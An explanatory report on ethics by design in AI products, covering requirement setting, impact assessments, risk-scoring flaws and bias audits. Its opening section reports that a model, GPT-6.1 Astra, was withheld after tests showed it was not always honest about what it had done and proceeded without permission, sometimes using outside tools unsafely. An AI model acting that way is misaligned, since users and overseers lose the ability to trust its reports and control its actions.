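# Ethics by design in AI products: how pre-release testing works and whether it reduces harm

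## What ethics by design is and where testing fits

Ethics by design is the practice of building ethical requirements into each stage of an AI product's development, instead of reviewing a finished product. The team writes down early what the product must and must not do to people. It then tests for those things before release, as it would for security or reliability, and holds the product back if the results are bad enough.

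OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without human help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article (Zeff, 2026), reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two areas of internal testing. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it would continue with a task without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", the phrase at the top of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

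That decision illustrates most of the procedure. OpenAI expected the model to report its actions truthfully and to stay within what the user had authorised, its researchers tested for both, and somebody had the authority to stop a launch that was at most weeks away. Zeff calls the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release on safety grounds. More often, a team that finds a fault adds a safeguard, such as a filter or a required human approval, to prevent or limit the harmful behaviour and releases the product anyway.

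### The basic terms

An ethical requirement is a property the product must have, derived from a value such as fairness and stated so that someone can check it. For example, *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021), a guidance note for the European Commission, says that people must know when they are dealing with an AI system. A tester can open the product and check whether it tells users that it is an AI system. "The system should be fair" becomes a requirement only when someone specifies which difference between which groups counts as a failure.

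A system is biased if it systematically treats groups of people differently, or works better for some groups than others, in a way its task cannot justify. Speech software that mishears one regional accent far more often than another is biased. But a screening tool can recommend mammograms mostly to women without being biased, because its task justifies the difference. Dainow and Brey trace bias to the input data, the modelling and the design of the algorithm, and add that fairness does not require identical outcomes for everyone.

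Some unintended consequences come from misuse, or from a product gradually being used for a purpose it wasn't built for. Others come from ordinary engineering. Dainow and Brey give the example of error logs, which can copy the personal data a program was handling when it failed. They also mention personalisation services that narrow people's choices because the developers did not know how some of their users live.

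Harm is the damage that people, organisations, society or the environment actually suffer. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences would be. People can be at risk from a product without using it. For example, a job applicant rejected by screening software may never have seen the software.

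NIST also warns that trying to remove all risk can be counterproductive, since no organisation can prevent every failure. It lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, within legal and industry limits. A product that passes its tests has therefore met a standard that someone chose. For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself.

### Where the idea came from

Ethics by design means building values such as fairness, transparency and human control into a system from the start. It extends privacy by design, which takes the same approach to protecting personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation turned a version of privacy by design into law.

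The term "ethics by design" became established in the late 2010s. In 2018, Dignum and colleagues defined it and proposed principles for it in *Ethics by Design: Necessity or Curse?*, and d'Aquin and colleagues listed what a methodology for AI research projects would have to contain. Neither paper gave engineers a complete procedure. The European Parliament nonetheless stated in a 2019 resolution on AI policy that any AI model put into use "should have ethics by design".

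Two EU-funded research projects on the ethics of new technology, SHERPA and SIENNA, developed the missing method between 2019 and 2021. SHERPA's *Ethics by Design* reports that researchers in EU programmes had little awareness of the ethical problems of AI and little guidance on them, so the EU risked funding work that damaged human rights. SHERPA recommended training and guidelines for Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, and the Commission took up the method in the 2021 note by Dainow and Brey.

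According to its disclaimer, the note is not official EU guidance, and applicants for Horizon Europe grants do not have to follow it. Dainow and Brey wrote it for researchers seeking grants, not for companies launching products. But their central instruction, that developers should treat ethical requirements "just the same as any other requirements for the system", also applies to companies.

The case for starting early is largely practical, because some properties are very hard to add at the end. For example, a system that approves personal loans must be able to explain each decision to the person concerned, and some deep learning techniques are poorly suited to that. A team that discovers this in the design phase can pick another technique, but a week before launch it would have to rebuild the product or drop the requirement. The work continues after release because even a well-built product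 can do damage in a setting its developers never considered.

### The order of work

The work has six steps. The table lists them alongside the four functions NIST uses to organise AI risk management: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes the functions in detail.

| Step | What the team does | Closest NIST function |
|---|---|---|
| Require | Turns values into properties that a tester can check | Map |
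| Assess | Writes an impact assessment: who could be affected, how, and how badly | Map |
| Test | Looks for bias and unsafe behaviour | Measure |
| Mitigate | Adds safeguards or changes the product, then tests again | Manage, then measure |
| Decide | Compares the results with the release criteria, the conditions the product must meet | Manage |
| Monitor | Watches the released product for incidents, events in which it caused harm or nearly did | Measure and manage |

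Govern has no row of its own because it applies to all six. It covers policies, training and lines of responsibility, including who is accountable for a decision to deploy.

The match is loose in places. NIST states that its actions are not a checklist and not necessarily an ordered set of steps. It puts an initial go/no-go decision right after mapping, when a team knows the context but may have tested very little. It also recommends testing both before deployment and regularly during operation. In real projects, teams repeat steps. They return to mitigation after a bad test result, and an incident after release can add a new requirement.

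NIST also has no separate function for the release decision. Microsoft aligns its internal rules with the NIST functions but adds one for release. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a central review before release that checks whether the product team has dealt with the risks it found. This addition is sensible because a team can record a bad score and still release the product on schedule if no one has to sign off on the results.

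The framework is voluntary. NIST is revising it, partly because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. One category under the govern function explicitly covers workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, so the instruction affects the function itself. The evaluation of fairness and bias is a separate item under measure, and NIST does not mention that item in its summary of the instruction.

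### Models, applications and deployers

"Testing the AI" can mean testing the model, the application or the deployer's use of it. A model is the trained system that turns an input into an output. An application is a product built on one or more models, with its own instructions, filters, interface and connections to other software. A deployer is the organisation that puts the application into use with real people. One company may fill all three roles, but each level needs its own tests because some faults at one level can't be found by testing another.

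The risks of an AI model can differ from those of a product built on it, as Microsoft's image generators show. Testers first tried MAI-Image-1 without safeguards, and it produced a limited set of harmful images in response to adversarial prompts. The team then added filters on prompts and images. Bing Image Creator, the consumer product that uses the successor model, MAI-Image-2, has further checks. Results for the bare model would therefore overstate the danger to Bing users, while those for Bing would be a poor guide to the products that outside developers build on the same model.

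Other faults exist only in the application. Copilot Health is a Microsoft product that answers health questions using a person's own records and data from wearable devices. Microsoft gives the example of a user who asks about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight. Calf pain after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot, so an answer that is accurate for calf pain in general could be dangerous for this user. A test of the model's medical knowledge would not catch the problem, because the missing information is about the user. Microsoft designed the product to ask follow-up questions and had more than 250 licensed clinicians, along with members of the public, judge its safety and clarity. This is the company's account of its own tests, but the reason for testing the application as well as the model is the same whoever runs the tests.

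NIST observes that a developer often has no information about how customers will use a system, and that deployers may not recognise that their particular use carries risks the developer never considered. Developers and deployers may also measure risk differently. Dainow and Brey note that explainability matters much less for a system that manages appointments than for one that approves loans, because its errors do less harm. A dental practice and a lender could therefore build on the same model and rightly hold it to different standards.

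Rules for deployers have been slow to arrive, even at Microsoft, which wrote the first version of its internal Responsible AI Standard in 2019 but added a chapter on deploying other companies' AI applications only in its latest revision. NIST is moving towards tests that fit the organisation instead of one-size-fits-all tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reported in August that a draft from the agency sets out a four-stage method organisations can use to build their own evaluations.

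### How common the work has become

The fullest picture of company practice comes from an August 2026 review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which covers 161 peer-reviewed studies that had appeared by August 2025. The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other disciplines, and followed citations until they found no new papers. They included only studies whose researchers had worked with people in industry, through interviews, surveys, workshops or similar methods, and excluded papers that merely presented a tool. Most of the studies (106) used interviews, with 27 participants on average, while 28 used surveys.

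The main trend is from improvised testing to routine testing. In the earlier studies, many practitioners had never tested a system for fairness. Those who had were often individual advocates or developers reacting to a public scandal, and some found biases by accident or began an assessment after a casual conversation at work. In studies published since 2023, Deng and colleagues find established in-house test procedures, jobs such as responsible AI engineer and AI ethics specialist, review boards, and documentation that counts towards some employees' performance targets. They describe the change as incomplete, and practitioners still report shortages of staff and time.

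Vaast's interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023 give some support for the trend. The practitioners described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, though this is better evidence of attitudes than of what teams do. A 2024 survey by Oldfield and colleagues found that more respondents rated fairness as important than in a 2019 survey by Holstein and colleagues, but the two surveys differed in design and sample.

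This evidence doesn't show what percentage of companies test their products. Interview studies rely on people who agree to talk, and once companies had created responsible AI jobs, researchers could recruit the people in those jobs. Part of the apparent change may therefore reflect who was available to interview. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed, so they know the field well and also have a stake in it.

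The samples lean heavily towards the West. Deng and colleagues count only nine papers with participants from Asia, against 62 with participants from the United Kingdom or the rest of Europe. They give conflicting figures for the United States, reporting in one passage that 130 of the 161 papers, about 80%, included American participants, and in another that 38% did. On either figure, the review is a much better guide to American and European companies than to Chinese or Indian ones.

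### Two questions to keep apart

The review also found that organisations in finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination law already applies, often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Formal adoption therefore doesn't show that an organisation tests competently.

Records can usually show whether a company followed its procedure. Microsoft counts nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. Both numbers are proxy measures, meaning they are counted in place of harm. They show that reviews took place, but they would be the same if every review had missed an important fault.

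Whether fewer people came to harm is a separate and harder question. Answering it requires counting the injuries, wrongful refusals or leaked records among the people a product affects, and comparing the total with what would have happened without the procedure. This can't be done for GPT-6.1 Astra because, although OpenAI's tests found a fault and the company acted on it, the model never reached the public, so there is no record of the harm it would have done.

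## Setting ethical requirements and assessing who could be harmed

Before a team can test a product, it has to decide what the product must and must not do, and who could be harmed if the product fails. For example, everyone at a company building a hypothetical chatbot to answer questions about symptoms and medicines will agree that it should be safe, fair and honest, but a tester can't check those goals until they are made more specific.

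### The European method

Dainow and Brey's method for the European Commission starts from six values that apply to every AI system. Respect for human agency means that people keep making their own decisions, so the chatbot must not deceive users or encourage them to become attached to it. Privacy and data governance covers what the company does with the symptoms people type in. Fairness includes giving people with different abilities and beliefs the same quality of service. Well-being covers individuals, society and the environment, so it includes the effects of the supply chain as well as those of bad advice. Transparency means that people can find out what the system is for, what goes into it and how it works. Accountability and oversight mean that people supervise the system and answer for its results.

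A team applies these values in five steps:

1. Assessment. The team compares the product's objectives with the six values. If the plan is to keep anxious users chatting for as long as possible, the team has to rethink the product itself.
2. Instantiation. The team restates each value as a characteristic that this particular product should have. These are its ethical requirements.
3. Mapping. The team turns each requirement into work, such as a feature, a limit on what the product may do, or a formal check of the data for bias.
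4. Application. The team decides where in its own development process each piece of work belongs.
5. Implementation. The team does the work, which takes far longer than the other steps.

The method gives engineers tasks instead of asking them to do ethical analysis, which few of them are trained in. Companies organise development in different ways, so the method divides it into six generic phases that a team can match to its own. Dainow and Brey attach 63 tasks to these phases.

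| Phase | Tasks | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Specification of objectives | 2 | Ask outsiders which ethical issues they see |
| Specification of requirements | 5 | Write a plan that names who carries out and monitors each later task |
| High-level design | 21 | Design a way for the system to record its decisions for later review |
| Data collection and preparation | 6 | Check whether data preparation has removed a minority group |
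| Detailed design and development | 21 | Check the algorithms for bias |
| Testing and evaluation | 8 | Find out whether users know they are dealing with an AI |

Two-thirds of the tasks fall in the two design phases and only eight in testing. The method's developers expect the final ethical tests to be little more than a formality if a team does the earlier work properly. This expectation is optimistic for products built on large language models, because nobody specifies their behaviour line by line. OpenAI, for example, discovered the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra by testing a finished model.

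Sixty-three tasks is also a lot for a small company. The developers answer that a project can take several person-years, so even half a percent of that time could come to weeks or months. But half a percent of five person-years, or roughly 1,100 working days, is only five and a half days, which leaves about 40 minutes per task. A team can skip tasks that don't apply and will be quicker the second time, but it should budget for more than half a percent.

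### One requirement from value to test

The rule that users must know they are dealing with an AI comes from the value of transparency, and it shows how the phases connect. When the chatbot team specifies its requirements, it checks its plans against this rule and finds that the product needs a way to tell users it is an AI. The team also adds a broader requirement that nothing in the interface or the answers should lead users to think the chatbot is human.

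In high-level design, the designers check the planned features for any that could mislead, such as a nurse's photograph beside the answers or a chatbot that talks about "my other patients". Labelling the product as a chatbot may not be enough. Dainow and Brey point out that people who don't know the word can mistake a labelled chatbot for a person.

In detailed design, the team chooses a component, perhaps a notice at the top of each conversation or a screen that users must accept before their first question, and the programmers build it. Testers then confirm that the notice appears on every device and ask people who have just used the chatbot what they thought they were talking to. If one user in five still believed that a nurse was typing, the chatbot would fail even if the notice appeared every time, because the requirement concerns what users know.

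Dainow and Brey set no pass mark, so the team must choose one. Suppose it decides that at least 95% of users must give the right answer. A test with 20 people is too small to show this, because even if all 20 answer correctly, the true share of users who would answer wrongly could be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. The team would need 59 people, all answering correctly, and another 59 to show the same for users over 70.

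### Starting from people instead of a list

IEEE, the international engineers' association, published a rival procedure in 2021 as the standard IEEE 7000. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) argues that a team should not begin with a list of values. It compares two voice assistants from 2017. When a user said "I am so sad", Amazon's Alexa answered that it wished it had arms for a cuddle, while the assistant from the Russian company Yandex replied that nobody had said life was fun. The choice between compassion and toughness could affect children who grow up with such a device, yet neither value appears on the usual lists for AI.

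Under IEEE 7000, a specialist called a Value Lead guides the team and a broad group of stakeholders, meaning people who can affect the product or whom it can affect, through three questions. Each comes from a school of moral philosophy:

- Utilitarianism: what good and bad effects would the system have if people used it on a large scale?
- Virtue ethics: what would it do in the long run to the character of the people it affects?
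- Duty ethics: which of the team's own principles does it touch that they would want society to keep?

If the product is for a culture with its own ethical tradition, the team can add a fourth question from that tradition. For the health chatbot, the question about character might lead the team to worry that people will lose confidence in judging minor complaints for themselves. A team working from the heading "well-being" could easily miss this risk.

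The team groups the answers around core values such as privacy. It then consults the law and the philosophical literature to fill gaps, because stakeholders rarely think of everything that data protection law covers. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the groups. The engineers turn each value into ethical requirements and enter them in a value register, where possible with a threshold that a tester can check. For informed consent, Spiekermann and Winkler suggest requiring that the information be instantly accessible and understandable to laypeople.

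Some of these requirements apply to the organisation rather than the software. Spiekermann and Winkler describe a shop app with a button that summons an assistant, which is useless unless the shop employs enough assistants. Likewise, if the chatbot has a "speak to a nurse" button, the company must pay nurses.

In one case study of the procedure, innovation management students examined a telemedicine start-up in Vienna and listed 54 ways its platform could violate a value and 63 values it could promote. In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) studied a digital toy, a food-delivery app and a telemedicine system, and found that questions from the three theories led participants to consider more values, and more varied and original ones. These results concern planning and don't show that the finished product treats people better. Spiekermann was also vice-chair of the group that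 wrote the standard.

There is weaker evidence that lists of values narrow people's thinking. Students in Vienna analysed a system for tracking older customers inside a fashion shop. A group that had read a list of values named privacy as the main issue. Another group, which had no list, went to the shop, talked to customers and concluded that getting help quickly mattered most. But only the second group talked to customers, which may explain the difference better than the missing list does.

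Under IEEE 7000, executives must still consider existing lists of ethical guidelines when they rank the values. Laws and human rights agreements can also move privacy back up the ranking, even if shoppers care more about help. A larger drawback for an AI team is that the standard covers systems of every kind. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Standard model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design* (2022), the version adopted internationally, it offers no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy. The European method includes tasks for both fairness and privacy.

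Another approach, embedded ethics, places an ethicist in the development team. The ethicist can object the same day a designer proposes the nurse's photograph, and can think through cases that neither a list nor a workshop anticipated. The developers of the European method object that most ethicists don't know how to build AI systems and so may not be able to tell engineers what to change. The arrangement also depends on one person staying in the job. Dainow and Brey still recommend that an ethicist, if one is available, help assess the objectives. They accept that in a small organisation a senior developer could take charge of ethical governance part-time.

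There is little evidence about which of these approaches gets better results. *Ethics by Design and Research Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (Jansen, Henschke and colleagues, 2021) noted that few projects had used the method when the European guidance appeared. The approaches can be combined, and they are good at different things. A list is the cheapest protection against familiar problems such as leaked data, and a company with no ethicist can use it. Open questions to stakeholders are worth the extra time when a product enters a part of life that the list wasn't written for. An ethicist is most useful for the remaining problems, where values conflict or nobody has faced the case before.

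### Deciding which products need a full assessment

The law requires an impact assessment for some products. For the rest, a company has to choose which features to assess thoroughly, because doing so for every new feature would overwhelm the assessors. With sensible initial sorting, called triage, most features can get a lighter assessment.

Microsoft employees answer a few factual questions about what they plan to release, and an automated system directs them to the relevant requirements, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). For the health chatbot, suitable questions would be whether it stores medical records, whether children will use it and whether it can order a prescription without a person's approval. These questions are better than asking a team whether its product is high-risk, because a team that wants to launch has a reason to say no. They also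 let people without expertise in ethics determine which requirements apply.

The main international guidance on the subject is ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Its final draft advises companies that assess only high-risk systems to write down what counts as high-risk and what triggers an assessment. It also suggests that companies can use a short version of the assessment to decide which systems need the full one.

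Triage mistakes can go unnoticed because products sent down the light route aren't examined closely enough to reveal them. Microsoft has added quality controls to its process. Any company can use a simple one, which is to have an independent reviewer repeat the triage for a random sample of light-route products. If the reviewer would have sent 3 out of 50 for full review, then about 60 in every 1,000 are missing a full review they should get.

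Microsoft gives its closest attention to what it calls Sensitive Uses. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare could
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, a risk with safety alert systems in factories
- restrict or undermine human rights, for example through cameras with computer vision that discourage people from gathering in public

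The health chatbot qualifies because bad advice can injure people. A general-purpose assistant may qualify too, even if its makers never meant it to give medical advice. Microsoft found that nearly one in five health-related conversations with its Copilot assistant involved someone assessing their own symptoms, so developers can't reasonably call such use unforeseeable.

Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI in the year to June 2026, or about ten per working day. Its Sensitive Uses team has processed over 1,900 cases since 2019, and almost a quarter of them, more than 450, arrived in the latest year. More than 30% of that year's cases involved agents or other software that acts with some autonomy. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences, which works out at fewer than 30 cases.

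A more useful figure for judging the programme would be the number of products it altered or stopped.

### What an impact assessment contains

The headings in ISO/IEC 42005's example template show roughly what the team has to write. The first part describes the system, including its purpose and its intended and unintended uses. For the chatbot, the intended use might be giving adults general information about common health complaints. Unintended uses would include parents asking about a baby's fever and people asking how much of a medicine is dangerous.

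The team then documents the data, including its quality, and the algorithms and models. A company that builds on another firm's language model may know little about its training data. It should record that gap, because it can't claim to have checked data it has never seen. Next, the team records where the product will be used, including regions and languages, because a chatbot that gives the emergency number for the wrong country could delay someone's call for help by several minutes.

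The template then covers people, separating those the system affects directly from other interested parties. The first group includes the chatbot's users and the children and elderly parents on whose behalf they ask, who may never use the product themselves. Other interested parties include doctors who receive more patients or whose patients arrive later than they should have.

The longest part of the guidance covers benefits and harms, including what happens when the system fails or when people misuse it in predictable ways. ISO/IEC define such misuse as use that the developer didn't intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour, including that of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Under this definition, the company has to account for a frightened user who leaves out half their symptoms. The last heading is for measures, and the team should tie each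 one to a harm it has listed.

ISO/IEC advise companies to consider a new assessment when the intended use, users, data, performance, operating environment or applicable law changes, and to complete it before they make the change. If a hospital wants to use the chatbot to decide who sees a doctor first, the old assessment for adults with common complaints would no longer be enough. The product would then affect access to healthcare, which Microsoft gives as an example of a consequential impact on life opportunities.

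### Consulting the people affected

Dainow and Brey recommend consulting outsiders while the team is still specifying objectives and requirements. The team should ask them what ethical issues they see and how to address those issues. These outsiders should vary in age, gender and ethnicity and include the main groups that the system will affect, directly or indirectly. Dainow and Brey also want the team to go back to stakeholders during testing and ask whether the product takes adequate account of their values and needs.

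For the chatbot, a team might interview people with long-term illnesses, carers, people who read poorly, and receptionists who answer the phone at a doctor's surgery. It would do better to begin with their experience than with the product, because "Tell me about the last time you weren't sure whether to call a doctor" will bring out more than "Would you use this app?" Afterwards, the team should record which requirements came from the interviews and tell participants what it did with the requirements it turned down.

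Deng and colleagues found that companies have begun to involve end users, domain experts and the people who label data, but that friction often hinders meaningful engagement. Microsoft, for example, has a youth council, runs workshops in which teenagers help write guidance on AI companions, and designs some technology together with communities in East Africa and South Asia. Such groups can tell a company a good deal about their own lives, but they can't represent everyone a product affects. Dainow and Brey warn that ethical problems often arise because a system affects people nobody expected it to affect, so they also want a channel for complaints after release.

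### Scoring the risks, and a flaw in the arithmetic

By this point the chatbot team may have dozens of possible harms and time to address only some of them. Many engineers would use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which ranks the ways a product can fail. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe the result would be, how often it is likely to occur, and how hard it would be to detect before it does damage. A detection score of 1 means the team would almost certainly catch the failure, and 10 means they would almost certainly miss it. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

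The register below uses invented scores.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a dangerous drug interaction because the user didn't mention a medicine | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |
| Misunderstands symptoms from users writing in a second language | 7 | 4 | 5 | 140 |
| Sends people with trivial complaints to a doctor | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Copies health details into an error log | 6 | 2 | 5 | 60 |
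| Lets a user believe that a nurse is answering | 5 | 3 | 3 | 45 |
| Tells someone having a heart attack to wait until morning | 10 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

The table usefully puts the drug interaction first because it is serious and hard to detect. A team that looked only at severity and frequency might have given it less attention. Alarmingly, the one failure likely to kill someone comes last, with a score of 10 × 1 × 2 = 20, while unnecessary trips to the doctor score 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A team that works down the list until the money runs out will reduce the unnecessary trips but leave the fatal error unfixed.

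The method multiplies the scores as if they were quantities, but they are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4, but a death is not two and a half times as bad as a wasted appointment. If the team scored the worst outcome 100 instead of 10, the order of severity would stay the same, but the fatal error's product would rise to 200, the highest in the table. A ranking that changes so much with the choice of numbers is a poor basis for deciding who gets protection. The 10-point scale also limits how high a rare disaster can score. With an occurrence score of 1, even a fatal failure that nobody could detect would reach only 100, less than the 125 for a failure that scores 5 on severity, occurrence and detection.

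In the occurrence score, "almost never" refers to a single conversation, but the chatbot may have a million a month. An error in one conversation out of 500,000 would then happen twice a month. An occurrence score of 1 is also a guess in most registers, because to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 500,000, the team would need about 1.5 million randomly chosen conversations without a single fatal error.

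A better rule is to sort by severity first. Any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 gets a safeguard and a decision by a named person, whatever its multiplied score, and the team uses those scores only to order the rest. For the heart attack, the safeguard could be a separate filter that recognises descriptions of chest pain and shows the local emergency number before the language model answers. Testers can then concentrate on emergencies, including misspelled and indirect descriptions, instead of waiting for one to turn up in random conversations.

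Some teams use a simpler grid that rates severity and likelihood as low, medium or high. *Making the Right Thing* (Jung, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) includes such a risk assessment matrix in its review of tools for choosing between AI products. The grid leaves out detection, but teams can easily mark everything in the top row as unacceptable unless they take further action.

### How the work fails, and how to tell

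Requirements are often too vague to test, including some in the European guidance. Dainow and Brey write there that AI systems should advance the interests and well-being of as many individuals as possible, but no test result could show that a chatbot had failed to do this. They also require any system that responds to voice commands and could cause physical harm to have a spoken emergency stop, which a tester can check quickly. A reviewer can find the vague requirements by asking what result would count as failing each one. If the team can't answer, it still needs to turn the value it wrote down into a requirement it can test.

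Deng and colleagues found that toolkits and guidelines are seldom tailored to the particular product, industry or way of working. Somebody on the team still has to work out what fairness means for people describing a rash in their second language.

Another common failure is to write the assessment after the design is fixed. This may be clear from the dates on the documents or from the list of measures. If every measure is a warning, a filter or a line in the terms of use, and none changes what the product does or what data it collects, the assessment probably began too late. Jung and colleagues cite a growing body of research which finds that teams often can't fix ethical problems once they have trained and deployed a model, and that some attempts to remove bias may make it worse. In other cases the problem is the product idea itself, which changes to the model can't fix.

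Late consultation leaves similar evidence. The company shows people a working product, asks for their opinion and changes the wording on a few screens. It may have a long report on its workshops, but nobody can point to a requirement that came from a participant. Carers might have said at the start that they needed a way to ask the chatbot questions on someone else's behalf. If they first say so two weeks before launch, the request goes on a list for the next version.

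The most serious failure in an ethics assessment is having no way to stop a project. Dainow and Brey say that a project should not proceed if the system's aim is fundamentally incompatible with the ethical requirements. But their checklist for assessing objectives has only two columns, one for "yes" and one for "no" with a note on how the team will mitigate the risk, so a team has nowhere to record that it should stop. A company can correct this by adding a third column for stopping and checking how many projects have been placed in it. If none have after several years and hundreds of assessments, the company probably doesn't treat stopping as a real option.

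A team can drop a risky product more easily if it has other ideas to pursue. Jung and colleagues designed a session in which a mixed team compares 10 to 20 product ideas in no more than two hours, weighing ethical risks together with cost, technical difficulty and whether anyone would want the product. For example, a company could drop a chatbot that gives medical advice in favour of one that helps patients prepare questions for their doctor, before spending a year on the first idea. In a trial, AI professionals were willing to discuss ethical risks at that stage and identified ideas with low risk and high benefit. They also said that they didn't often brainstorm new products in their normal work. If someone else has already chosen the product, the people assessing it can improve it but have little chance to propose a different one.

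## Testing for bias

A fairness requirement is only useful if someone measures whether the product meets it. For a product that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as a program that screens job applicants, testers count the decisions and errors for each group and compare the totals. A chatbot produces text, so testers have to compare answers that may differ in many harmless ways. In both cases, testers should first ask where bias could come from, because the usual test scores don't reveal every source.

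### Where bias enters

Bias often starts with data that doesn't represent the people a product will serve. For example, hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers train this software mostly on data from adults, whose normal vital signs differ sharply from those of newborns. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) therefore gives newborns as the clearest example of a group whose sepsis cases the software could miss.

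A high average score can hide bias. Roy and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues of software that reads chest X-rays. The software scored above 0.90 overall at ranking sick patients above healthy ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but it missed disease most often in people who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group.

Adding more people to the data won't help if the measurements are wrong. In another study that Roy and colleagues cite, pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. A model that relies on those readings can repeat the error even if its training data includes many Black patients.

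Bias can also enter through proxies, which are information that indirectly reveals group membership. A screening program may never receive an applicant's race, but the applicant's postcode, college or membership of a society for Black engineers can suggest it. Medical records also contain indirect information about a patient's neighbourhood, income and past access to care.

Finally, a product that passed its tests in one place can fail in another. Roy and colleagues describe a sepsis model that is among the most widely used prediction tools in US hospitals. Outside researchers found that it was much worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from other patients than its developer had reported, and that it missed a large fraction of cases at the recommended alarm setting. They measured its performance across all patients, but in a hospital with an unusual mix of patients, the additional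 missed cases could be mainly in one group. A hospital that buys such a model should repeat the bias tests on its own patients.

### When a model predicts the wrong thing

A model can be biased even when its data is complete and its predictions are accurate, if its developers chose the wrong quantity for it to predict. The best-known case is software that US health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

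The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on White patients who were equally ill, and the software gave them lower scores. Black patients made up 17.7% of those receiving extra help, and *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that their share would rise to 46.5% without the disparity.

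An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the fault because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, the cost predictions were equally good for both groups. To find it, testers have to compare the scores with something closer to the product's purpose, such as the number of chronic illnesses a patient has. The same paper compares three possible targets (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) using records from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. It reports that this sample is enough to identify the least biased target.

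Changing the target can reduce bias. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was much fairer and also more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The 46.5% is an estimate of what would happen if the disparity disappeared, not a count from hospitals that use the corrected version. The original finding also comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

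The same mistake is easy to make in hiring. If a company trains a model on its past promotions, the model learns to predict whom managers promoted, not necessarily who did the job well. A more accurate model would only reproduce the managers' preferences more closely.

### Three measures of fairness

Testers of a product that selects people commonly compare three quantities:

- **Selection-rate ratio:** the share of one group that the system selects, divided by the share of the most-selected group. A ratio of 1 means equal selection rates.
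- **True-positive rate:** the share of qualified people whom the system selects. If the rates are equal, a qualified person has the same chance in either group.
- **Precision:** the share of selected people who are qualified. If precision is equal, being selected means the same thing for both groups.

Many toolkits use other names. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, for instance, calls equal selection rates "demographic parity" and equal true-positive rates "equal opportunity".

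The selection-rate ratio is the easiest to calculate because testers need only the program's decisions. To calculate the true-positive rate, they must also know how many of the rejected people were qualified, which an employer usually doesn't find out. Testers can estimate this by having assessors judge a random sample from each group without seeing the applicants' names or the program's decisions.

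### A worked audit of a hiring screener

An audit is an examination against stated criteria, and New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Suppose an employer audits a program that decides which applicants get an interview. The numbers below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 400 |
| Qualified | 500 | 160 |
| Selected | 300 | 84 |
| Selected and qualified | 270 | 72 |
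| Selection rate | 30% | 21% |
| True-positive rate | 54% | 45% |
| Precision | 90% | 86% |

The employer's screener has a selection-rate ratio of 21% divided by 30%, or 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below that threshold as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure puts a group at a disadvantage.

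But another 1,400 applicants would have given a somewhat different ratio. To estimate how different, testers can use the standard error of the ratio's logarithm:

√(0.70/300 + 0.79/84) ≈ 0.108

Here 0.70 and 0.79 are the shares of the two groups that the program rejected, and 300 and 84 are how many members of each it selected. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.108), or about 1.24, gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.87.

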